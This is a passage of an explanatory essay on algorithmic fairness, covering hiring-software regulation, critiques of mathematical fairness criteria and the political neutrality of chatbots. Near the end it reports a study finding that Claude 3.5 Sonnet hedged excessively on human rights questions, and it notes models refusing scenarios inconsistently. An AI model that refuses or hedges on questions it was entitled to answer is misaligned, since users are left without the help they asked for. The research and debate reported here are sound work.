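The federal personnel office removed the guidelines from its own hiring rules on July 31, though the law firm NT Lakis expects this to have little effect on private employers. The EEOC plans to rescind the guidelines too. The National Law Review reports that the agency's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027, but that the agency had not yet issued one. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review. Another law firm, Ogletree Deakins, notes that the agenda is a statement of intent and does not itself change the law.

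The government will also have less data for detecting discrimination. In July the EEOC (2026) proposed to end the reports in which large employers state the race and sex of their workers. The commission voted 2–1 on December 8 to stop collecting them from companies, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). Bommasani and colleagues had recommended that agencies instead monitor hiring more closely and use their powers to obtain data from software vendors.

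New York City still regulates hiring software through Local Law 144, which since July 2023 has required employers to have a bias audit before they use it to screen applicants. The law has had limited effect, partly because employers have considerable freedom to decide whether it covers them. The city's guidance also describes a vendor giving an auditor data from several employers, and its worked example appears to pool the data. An auditor who pooled the pymetrics data would have reported an impact ratio of 0.90 for Black applicants and missed the gaps in all 82 positions.

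## What does turning fairness into mathematics leave out, and what does it add?

Amsterdam and pymetrics both ended up with models that failed fairness tests they had chosen themselves. Some critics think a model could pass every such test and still be unjust. Green (2022), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, considers a pretrial risk score that never makes a mistake. Suppose 500 of 1,000 defendants in group A would reoffend, and 200 of 1,000 in group B. The score flags exactly those people, so it satisfies equalised odds and predictive parity. If the court detains everyone flagged, it will jail half of group A and a fifth of group B. Green attributes the higher rate of reoffending among Black Americans to past and present discrimination, and concludes that even this score would punish Black communities for conditions others had imposed on them.

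Comparing groups can also miss wrongs that have nothing to do with groups. Fazelpour and Lipton (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, describe a judge who refuses parole to everyone without considering their cases. The judge satisfies statistical parity and equalised odds, but every prisoner was entitled to a proper hearing. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, asks whether using COMPAS would have been just if ProPublica had found no racial gap in its error rates. Some people object to jailing anyone for a crime they have not yet committed, and they would still object if the error rates were equal.

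### Five abstraction errors

Programmers learn to use abstraction, which means describing a system by its inputs and outputs and ignoring everything else. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argue that fairness is a property of whole institutions, such as a court with its judges, police and rules, so it is a mistake to look for it in the software alone. They describe five ways of making this mistake, which they call traps.

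The *framing trap* is failing to model everything that produces the decision. Suppose that in each racial group, a risk score wrongly flags 20% of the defendants who would not reoffend. The judge overrules the score and releases a quarter of the wrongly flagged white defendants but only a tenth of the Black ones. The court then needlessly detains 15% of the white defendants who would not reoffend and 18% of the Black ones. The developers correctly guaranteed equal error rates for the score, but their guarantee did not cover the detentions.

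Programmers also value code that they can reuse anywhere, which leads to the *portability trap*. A tool that equalises false positive rates may suit a court, where a false positive can put someone in jail. In hiring software that picks people to interview, a false positive is an unsuitable applicant who gets an interview, which takes about an hour of the employer's time. The same tool would equalise the rate of this minor mistake but not the rate at which the software rejects suitable applicants.

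People fall into the *formalism trap* when they treat a formula as the whole meaning of fairness. An employer who sacks someone because of their race breaks the law, but one who sacks them for stealing does not. The outcome is the same, so a criterion based only on outcomes can't distinguish the two. What counts as discrimination also changes as courts, legislatures and campaigners argue about it, but software applies its developers' definition until somebody changes it.

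The *ripple effect trap* is overlooking how people change their behaviour in response to a new technology. Judges have at least seven reasons for punishing someone, including rehabilitation, deterrence and retribution. A risk score measures only how dangerous the offender is likely to be, so judges who see one in every case may start to give dangerousness more weight than the other reasons. Selbst and colleagues present this as a possibility rather than a finding.

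Finally, someone who starts from the technology may never ask whether it is needed, a mistake called the *solutionism trap*. For example, a court might buy software to predict which defendants will miss a hearing without considering whether to offer them transport.

Two of the five researchers, Sorelle Friedler and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, had helped develop the mathematics they were criticising, and the group does not want to abandon it. They recommend that a model include at least one social element, such as the judge, along with the software. This is a practical answer to the framing trap when courts keep good records of what judges do. It is harder to apply to ripple effects, because nobody has data on how judges will react to a score they have never seen.

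### Algorithmic formalism

Green and Viljoen (2020), in *Algorithmic Realism*, trace such mistakes to a way of thinking they call *algorithmic formalism*, in which computer scientists see their work as neutral, consider only what an algorithm can represent, and assume that algorithms suit every problem.

A developer who accepts the police's existing definition of crime takes the side of whoever wrote it, though the choice may feel neutral. Traffic planning shows the second habit most clearly. Planners used models in which wider roads reduce congestion. The models left out the people who would drive more once the roads were clear, and the new roads filled up again.

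The assumption that algorithms suit every problem affects how people respond to criticism. When researchers showed that face-analysis software did worst on dark-skinned women, developers mostly tried to make it more accurate, and one data-collection effort targeted homeless people of colour for photographs. Green and Viljoen argue that more accurate face recognition does not address the harm the technology can do when it works, and may make people more willing to accept the technology. They think fairness research has the same weakness, because it adds a new quantity to the calculation without changing how computer scientists reason.

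Green and Viljoen compare this with a change in American law. In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the Supreme Court struck down a limit on employees' working hours because it interfered with their liberty to make contracts. Critics later known as legal realists replied that a principle such as liberty can support several conflicting decisions, so judges who claim to deduce the answer are really making policy. They wanted judges to consider actual working conditions and the effects of a ruling. Legal realism added to formal reasoning without replacing it, and Green and Viljoen want the same for computer science. They accept that formal methods bring clarity and make complicated problems manageable, and that nobody could run a water system without them.

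The comparison has a drawback for their argument, because formal rules limit what officials can do, which is partly why people want them. A judge with more freedom to consider the circumstances also has more freedom to act on prejudice.

### Fairness criteria as ideal theory

Political philosophers distinguish two ways of thinking about justice. In *ideal theory*, they describe a perfectly just society and then judge the real one by how far it falls short. In *non-ideal theory*, they start from a particular injustice, identify its causes and ask who should put it right. Fazelpour and Lipton argue that most fairness research is ideal theory on a small scale. A researcher imagines a fair world in which, say, men and women are admitted to a course at equal rates, measures the gap between that world and the data, and trains a model to close it.

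Similar gaps can have very different causes. In American higher education, white students are under-represented compared with Asian students, and Black students compared with white students. Both gaps violate statistical parity, but Black students' under-representation results from a long history of discrimination, whereas Asian students did well despite discrimination against them. A criterion that treats all groups symmetrically would call for the same correction in both cases.

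Closing a gap without asking about its cause can also backfire. Lipton and two colleagues studied algorithms that must admit men and women at equal rates without using sex as an input. On data from a graduate programme in computer science, such an algorithm favoured applicants whose applications resembled those of women. It gave extra credit for an interest in human-computer interaction, a field that many women already chose, and marked down applicants in male-dominated fields such as machine learning, including the women, who were most needed there.

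A gap between groups also doesn't show who is responsible for it. If discrimination in schools leaves some applicants less qualified, an employer's data will reflect the difference but won't show how much of it the employer should correct.

This view helps explain the impossibility theorems. A lender controls its own predictions, but not applicants' histories or whether they repay. According to Fazelpour and Lipton, the theorems show that a decision-maker acting alone in an unjust world can't remove every disparity, not that fairness is impossible.

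Fazelpour and Lipton's argument is most convincing against companies that treat meeting a fairness criterion as proof that their system is fair. They quote pymetrics' claim that its system was "proven to be free of gender and ethnic bias", which rested on one kind of parity. The argument is less convincing against auditors who use the same criterion to decide where to investigate, and they accept that many criteria are useful for this. Researchers who use formal methods can also study causes and consequences, as Liu and colleagues did when they modelled how loans change borrowers' credit scores.

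### Green's substantive alternative

Green tries to turn these criticisms into a method, which he calls *substantive algorithmic fairness*. Formal equality means treating people alike if they are alike at the moment of decision. Substantive equality aims to end the social hierarchies that made them different. The method has three steps:

1. Ask whether the disparity in the data reflects a social hierarchy, and whether the decision makes that hierarchy worse. If neither is true, the ordinary fairness criteria are appropriate.
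2. If either is true, look for reforms that reduce the disparity before the decision, or that reduce the harm the decision does.
3. Only then ask whether an algorithm would help with those reforms.

For pretrial risk scores, Green answers yes to both questions in the first step. Black defendants' higher recorded risk reflects racial hierarchy, and detention deepens it by taking away people's freedom and often their jobs. Reforms before the decision could include legalising conduct that legislators criminalised to control minorities, and improving access to education, welfare and housing, all of which research has linked to lower crime. Courts could reduce the harm of the decision by detaining fewer people and offering high-risk defendants support. Green cites several jurisdictions that stopped seeking detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies and saw no increase in reoffending.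 In the third step, algorithms could find people entitled to have their criminal records cleared, or direct help to defendants who need it.

Green describes this as an escape from the impossibility of fairness. For reforms of the first kind, that is literally true if they succeed completely, because the theorems would no longer apply if Black and white defendants reoffended at the same rate. But this could take decades, and courts have to make decisions about defendants in the meantime.

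A court can reduce the harm done by a model's mistakes without changing the model's error rates. In the earlier example, where about 80% of the model's flags were right, it wrongly flagged 100 of the 500 people in group A who would not reoffend and 40 of the 800 in group B, rates of 20% and 5%. Suppose that instead of detaining everyone flagged, the court detains only a tenth of them, chosen without regard to group or later conduct. It now needlessly jails about 10 of these people from group A and 4 from group B, or 2% and 0.5%. Those in group A are still four times as likely to be needlessly jailed, but the gap has shrunk from 15 percentage points to 1.5, and 126 fewer people are needlessly jailed. That seems a much greater improvement than equalising the two rates would have been.

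If people were offered support instead of detention, the most serious mistake would become failing to help someone who needed it. If there weren't enough places for everyone, somebody would again have to choose between criteria.

Green mostly changes the question from how to divide a harm fairly to whether the harm is necessary. A legislature can act on the new question more easily than a court official who has to choose a score this year. Green admits that the method does not end disagreement about values. People who defend formal fairness tend to answer no at the first step, even about pretrial detention, and calculation will not change their minds.

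### What formal methods make visible

In 2018 Jon Kleinberg, who had helped prove the impossibility theorem for scores, and other colleagues argued that algorithms can make discrimination easier to detect, because investigators can examine the label, inputs and objective the developers chose. Green quotes them as saying that algorithms "force us to make more explicit judgments about underlying principles".

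Some of the best evidence for this comes from systems that turned out to be biased. Obermeyer and colleagues could compare health scores trained on different labels, and the researchers who studied pymetrics could run the same applicants through hundreds of models. If hundreds of recruiters judged the same people, fatigue or knowledge of the study would affect the results.

Narayanan criticises fairness research but agrees that bias is easier to measure in a centralised automated system than in scattered human decisions. He also credits public pressure with some corrections. Amazon scrapped software for screening CVs after finding it biased by gender, and a British police force changed a risk tool that flagged too many people from poor neighbourhoods.

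However, detection depends on access and on investigators asking the right question. Narayanan complains that companies selling hiring software advertise their bias audits but, as far as he knows, have never let outsiders check whether the software can identify good workers. When journalists tested one product that rated applicants from videos, adding a bookshelf to the background raised the score. Such a tool could still pass a bias audit if applicants in every group were equally likely to have a bookshelf behind them.

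In a broader defence in 2020, Rediet Abebe and colleagues argued that computing can help social change by diagnosing problems through measurement and by rebutting claims about what technology can do. The impossibility theorems are a good example of rebuttal, since they show that no vendor can sell an imperfect score that satisfies everyone. Fish and Stark (2021) take a middle position in *Reflexive Design for Fairness and Other Human Values in Formal Models*. They accept that a formal model can clarify a disagreement about fairness, but only if it bears a reasonable relation to the value it represents and people use it for a purpose that serves that value.

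Quantifying a trade-off can support the reforms that critics of formal methods want. Many researchers leave it to society to decide how bad needless detention is compared with a crime. Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson instead asked people to choose between being the victim of various crimes and spending different lengths of time in jail. Respondents thought even short periods in jail were so bad that, by the researchers' calculation, no existing risk score could identify anyone dangerous enough to detain. Survey answers about imaginary crimes are rough evidence, but the study's conclusion is more radical than those of most fairness audits.

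### Judges who depart from the score

Defenders also point out that the alternative to a biased model is often a biased person. Amsterdam's caseworkers had biases too. In a simulation of bail decisions that Narayanan cites, Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that following an algorithm's predictions could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. Racial disparities could shrink in either case.

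Such gains have not appeared in real courts. Green writes that risk scores have not produced the expected increase in releases, largely because judges responded to them in punitive and racially biased ways. He cites Albright's 2019 study of bail decisions in Kentucky, among other work. Narayanan quotes research on Kentucky that found the score helped white defendants more than Black defendants because judges in mostly white rural counties became more lenient than judges in racially mixed urban ones. This gap could arise even if every judge treated Black and white defendants alike.

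Someone who trusts the score will conclude that judges should have less freedom to ignore it. But the Kentucky results also support Selbst and colleagues, because checking the score alone would have revealed neither problem. The results favour formal methods in one respect, because once a court records the score's recommendations, researchers can measure how often judges depart from them and for whom.

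### Who should make the choices that mathematics leaves open?

Green wants disadvantaged communities to have a strong voice in deciding whether a hierarchy exists and whether to use an algorithm at all. Narayanan thinks that such questions belong to democratic politics and that fairness researchers have avoided the work of changing public opinion. These proposals may conflict, because a majority might reject what the affected community asks for. Narayanan notes that redistribution is unpopular with the American public.

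Bachmann and colleagues describe how a group could use social choice theory to settle some of the details. Before development starts, the people affected would agree on tests that the finished system must pass. Suppose five groups propose limits of 1, 2, 5, 6 and 20 percentage points on the gap in error rates. The average is 6.8 points, but the last group could raise it to 12.8 by asking for 50. The median is 5 either way, so the last group would gain nothing by exaggerating. The groups could use other voting methods to choose which measures to use, or what mixture of data to train on.

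They also suggest testing whether a system responds to people's stated preferences. One requirement is that nobody should get a worse result by taking part than by staying away, which some voting methods don't guarantee. Another common requirement, that everyone's vote count equally, is too weak on its own, because a company could meet it by ignoring everybody.

Voting has its own impossibility results. Suppose three equally large groups rank three criteria.

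| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | Equalised odds | Statistical parity | Predictive parity |
| Judges | Predictive parity | Equalised odds | Statistical parity |
| Campaigners | Statistical parity | Predictive parity | Equalised odds |

Two of the three groups prefer equalised odds to statistical parity, two prefer statistical parity to predictive parity, and two prefer predictive parity to equalised odds. So whichever criterion the court adopts, a majority would prefer a different one.

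People may also not know how they rank such abstractions. Narayanan draws on the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who argued in 1959 that officials learn which values they put first only by comparing specific policies. If Lindblom was right, asking defendants to vote on equalised odds is less useful than showing them who would be detained under each version of a score. Narayanan suggests that people may have to discuss goals while developers build and test the model, instead of settling them beforehand.

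The proposal by Bachmann and colleagues is untested, and it doesn't settle who counts as affected or how much weight each group should get. They also say that developers could easily cite technical requirements to override the public. There is some practical evidence from Amsterdam, where the Participation Council got some of Smart Check's inputs removed, but the city continued the project for another 20 months after the council asked it to stop.

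## Can a language model be made neutral?

A risk-scoring or hiring model produces one result per person, and an auditor can count how often it is wrong for each group. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes text. If someone asks one whether their country should admit more immigrants, it could give thousands of different answers, and no record shows which is correct, so an auditor can't calculate a false positive rate.

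An auditor could still make some comparisons between groups, such as checking whether a chatbot makes more factual mistakes when people write in a particular dialect. But on political questions, the groups being compared often disagree about the answer, so they will also disagree about what counts as a mistake.

### Where the choices enter

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. Somebody decides which text to collect and which to filter out. A filter meant to remove abuse might remove more of one side's writing about immigration than the other's. According to *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025), bias in training data is often unintentional, but people sometimes introduce it on purpose to influence what the model writes.

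Developers then pay people to compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. Their choices can depend on the instructions they are given. A rater told to prefer accurate answers may mark down a sympathetic summary of a view they think is false, but may reward the same summary if told to prefer fair answers.

Some developers also train models on written principles. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, published several in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025). One is that the model should answer so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal. Another is that it is not the model's place to push people to challenge their perspectives. Someone who thinks a good adviser should challenge prejudice would reject this second principle. Anthropic rewards the model in training for answers that fit these principles. It also gives Claude a *system prompt*, a set of instructions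 the model receives before each conversation. A small number of people usually make such decisions, as Bachmann and colleagues point out.

### Sixty raters against forty

Suppose 100 raters compare two answers to a question about gun control, and 60 prefer answer A while 40 prefer answer B. Developers commonly use such comparisons to train a *reward model*, which gives every answer a number, r. The standard formula is

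P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(r<sub>A</sub> − r<sub>B</sub>)</sup>).

If 60 of 100 raters prefer answer A to answer B, a reward model fits the votes best when r<sub>A</sub> − r<sub>B</sub> = ln(60/40), or about 0.41. That number doesn't show who the other 40 were. They might have been careless raters or all the gun owners in the sample.

The developers next train the language model to write answers that earn high rewards. With no other constraint, it will learn to write A every time. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If the original model wrote A and B equally often, the new odds of A against B are e<sup>0.41/β</sup>, where β is the strength of the penalty. When β is 1, the model writes A 60% of the time. When β is 0.1, it writes A 98% of the time, although 40% of the raters preferred B.

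A compromise answer doesn't necessarily help. If all 100 raters rank answer C second, C loses to A by 60 votes to 40, and A still gets the highest reward.

Asking raters to score answers instead of voting for one could change which answer wins. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 7,434 people in the United States how much they approved of chatbots' answers on 20 disputed issues, on a scale from 0 to 1. Answers written from the liberal side scored 0.75 with people on that side and 0.47 with people on the conservative side. Answers with a paragraph for each side scored 0.69 and 0.68. With 60 liberal and 40 conservative raters, the balanced answer would win on average score, 0.69 to 0.64, but would lose a vote by 60 to 40 if every rater chose the answer their own side liked better.

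### What could "neutral" mean?

People who want a neutral chatbot may want quite different things. Suppose 60% of people in a country think abortion should be legal in most cases, and someone asks a chatbot whether it should be.

| Idea of neutrality | What the chatbot does |
|---|---|
| Not taking sides | It declines to answer. |
| Equal coverage | It gives each side one paragraph. |
| Matching public opinion | It answers yes in 60% of conversations and no in the rest. |
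| Equal approval | It gives the answer that both sides approve of equally, and as highly as possible. |
| Equal treatment of requests | It helps as much with an essay for legal abortion as with one against, but this idea doesn't settle how it should answer the question itself. |

A chatbot's refusals are neutral only if they are consistent. *Poli-Bias* (2026) tested models on scenarios about international conflicts. Two versions of the Chinese model Qwen3.5 rejected the premise of a scenario for one country but not the other in 22.3% and 14.2% of pairs. No other model did so in more than 2.8%.

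Equal coverage requires someone to decide which views deserve to be included. Wikipedia asks its editors to cover significant views in proportion, and *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) used a definition based on that rule to compare the two encyclopedias. Proportional coverage would give a fringe theory about vaccines much less space than the medical consensus, whereas strictly equal coverage would give them the same space.

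Researchers often compare chatbots with opinion surveys, but as Stray and colleagues note, nobody has argued that the distribution of public opinion is neutral. A chatbot that matched public opinion would give many people a one-sided answer, and it would have to change its answers from country to country.

Stray and colleagues favour equal approval. They first set aside any answer that could be improved for one side without making it worse for the other, then choose the remaining answer with the smallest gap in approval between the sides. Their reason is that mediators stay neutral so that both sides will keep trusting them, and a chatbot could do the same.

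The balanced answer came closest to this standard on 60% of the issues, and on average each side's approval of it was less than 10 points lower than for an answer that took its side. On abortion, however, conservatives' approval was 26 points lower, because many disapproved of including the other side at all. One participant wrote of school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin". Both sides could also approve equally of an answer that flatters them with the same falsehood, though Stray and colleagues expect opponents to object quickly to false claims.

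### How developers graded their own models

*Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, tested its models. The test had about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, with wording that ranged from angry liberal to angry conservative. OpenAI's GPT-5 thinking model graded the answers from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. It gave higher scores to answers that dismissed the user's view, amplified it, stated political opinions as the model's own, covered only one side, or refused the question without a good reason.

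The older models o3 and GPT-4o had bias scores of up to 0.138 and 0.107 respectively, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Angry liberal questions produced more bias than angry conservative ones. Even the example answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity scored above zero.

OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real answers showed signs of political bias. That is a percentage of all answers, including those about recipes and spreadsheets. If one answer in 100 were political, 0.01% of all answers would be 1% of the political ones. OpenAI also judged objectivity by its own rules for its models, so the test can't show whether those rules are fair.

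Anthropic tested whether a language model responds similarly to requests from opposing political sides. It wrote 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. One pair, for example, consisted of a request to argue for the Democrats' approach to healthcare and a request to argue for the Republicans'. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two answers were similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. This is a sensible standard for persuasive essays, but it is less suitable for requests for research that supports a position, because one side may have better research.

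Anthropic's models scored 94% and 95%, close to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (97%) and xAI's Grok 4 (96%). OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89% and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%. But Claude was tested with a system prompt instructing it to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini had no system prompt. Anthropic acknowledges that these instructions can appreciably affect the results.

A model may be biased when it grades itself and its competitors, so Anthropic repeated part of the test with GPT-5 as the grader. The two graders agreed on 92% of pairs and differed most over Llama 4. Human graders agreed on 85% in a similar exercise. A measure can be reliable in this way without being valid. The *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer was polite but never did what the user had asked.

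### What independent tests found

The approval ratings that Stray and colleagues collected offer a partial check on Anthropic's results, although most of the models were newer versions.

| Developer | Anthropic's even-handedness score (2025) | Approval on the liberal side (2026) | Approval on the conservative side (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 97% | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| xAI | 96% | 0.61 | 0.60 |
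| Anthropic | 94–95% | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| OpenAI | 89% | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Meta | 66% | 0.70 | 0.59 |

The two developers with the lowest even-handedness scores also had the widest gaps in approval, so the tests seem to measure something in common. But Google's model leaned clearly liberal in the ratings, despite Google's near-perfect score the year before. Grok had almost no gap, mainly because liberals liked it less than they liked the other models. The averages also hide differences between issues. On school vouchers, most of the chatbots' ordinary answers were more popular with conservatives.

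Most tests use American English. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write about 14 topics in 16 languages. Each model wrote passages for a position, passages against it and neutral ones, and the researchers measured where the neutral passages fell between the other two. Where they fell depended more on the language of the prompt than on the model. Some of the language effect may come from the translations, since every model received the same translated phrases. But both effects were small. About 88% of the variation was between neutral passages that the same model wrote in the same language on the same topic, in response to differently worded prompts.

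The researchers also ran a version of Anthropic's paired test on 12,318 pairs and found that 14.5% were not even-handed. The worst topics were gender, immigration and climate change, and unequal help usually favoured the side arguing for a policy. Results from three grader models matched on the topics and the direction of the bias, but the share of pairs graded even-handed ranged from 85.9% to 97.2%, a wider spread than among the top five models in Anthropic's test.

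Any paired test also depends on someone's judgement of which pairs are fair. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) matches Obama with Reagan and socialism with capitalism. A historian might describe the members of either pair differently without being biased.

### The American neutrality requirement

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that tells federal agencies to buy only language models developed under two principles. The models must be truthful, and they must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

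The order's examples include an image generator that changed the race of America's Founding Fathers, which almost anyone would call a mistake. But the order also lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" as parts of DEI. Researchers study both, and a model that avoided them would favour people who think they don't exist.

The order is less strict than this suggests. It bars developers only from *intentionally* building in partisan judgements, and allows even those if the user asks for them or can readily find out about them. Vendors can meet the neutrality principle by disclosing documents such as the system prompt or test results.

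That December, the director of the White House budget office issued a memo on how to apply the order. The memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), gave agencies until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Agencies must ask vendors for basic documents and a way for users to report biased answers. They may also ask for the results of bias tests, such as those using paired political prompts, but the memo sets no passing score. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, criticised the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves.

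The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, had trouble writing the principles into a contract. Its March 2026 draft asked contractors to make "commercial efforts" to comply. The June draft required them to "ensure" compliance and dropped the mention of DEI, according to Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*. The June draft also listed places where ideology could enter a model, including the choice of training data and the system prompt. Technology companies objected to the principles, among other things, as Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*.

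The GSA clause that took effect on October 19 mostly drops the term "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on partisan judgements. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factually. The government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend their use at any time. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that a day later the Pentagon told its buyers that following the original principles was mandatory and gave them contract templates. A company that sells the same model to the GSA and the Pentagon may have to promise them different things.

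### Is neutrality impossible?

Fisher and colleagues define political neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and argue that nobody can fully achieve it:

1. People who try to be neutral rely on values such as tolerance and civility, which some political views reject.
2. The political spectrum has no neutral point, because moderates hold a position too.
3. Saying nothing helps whichever side is already stronger.
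4. Nobody can confirm that an act was neutral, because its effects are uncertain and other people's intentions are hidden.

They add that training data and raters introduce biases that developers don't yet know how to fully remove. A model's answers also vary at random, so a model that is neutral on average can still give a biased answer.

The first step is persuasive and resembles the case against the value-free ideal in science. But it doesn't show that a neutral chatbot must take sides in every dispute, because a referee can value fair play without favouring either team. The third step is true of some cases, such as a war between a strong country and a weak one, but it is less clear which side gains when a chatbot declines to say who should win a close election. The fourth step concerns proof of neutrality rather than neutrality itself, since an act could be neutral even if nobody could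 verify it.

Fisher and colleagues accept that a narrower kind of neutrality may be possible. A government might justify its policies without claiming that one way of life is better than another, as long as people accept the value of tolerance behind this approach. Stray and colleagues offer another reply, that developers can measure equal approval and often get close to it. Whether approval counts as equal still depends on whom developers survey and how they divide people into sides.

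Fisher and colleagues recommend approximating neutrality, since it "can be a matter of degree", a phrase they take from the philosopher Joseph Raz. They describe eight ways to do this, including refusing to answer and presenting all reasonable views. A chatbot could also label its own bias, or its developer could publish the model's political leanings in something like a food label. The chatbot could adopt each user's views, which gives people what they want but may reinforce their prejudices. Or a country could have many chatbots with different leanings, as it has newspapers, though people would need to know each one's leanings.

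Choosing between these methods requires a judgement about each question. Fisher and colleagues tested several models on questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and on questions of political opinion. They thought the human rights questions deserved a direct answer, and they wanted several views, or one openly labelled view, on the political ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several views on 68.8% of the human rights questions, which they counted as excessive caution. A government that rejects the Declaration's right to change one's religion would probably have wanted several views on the human rights questions too.
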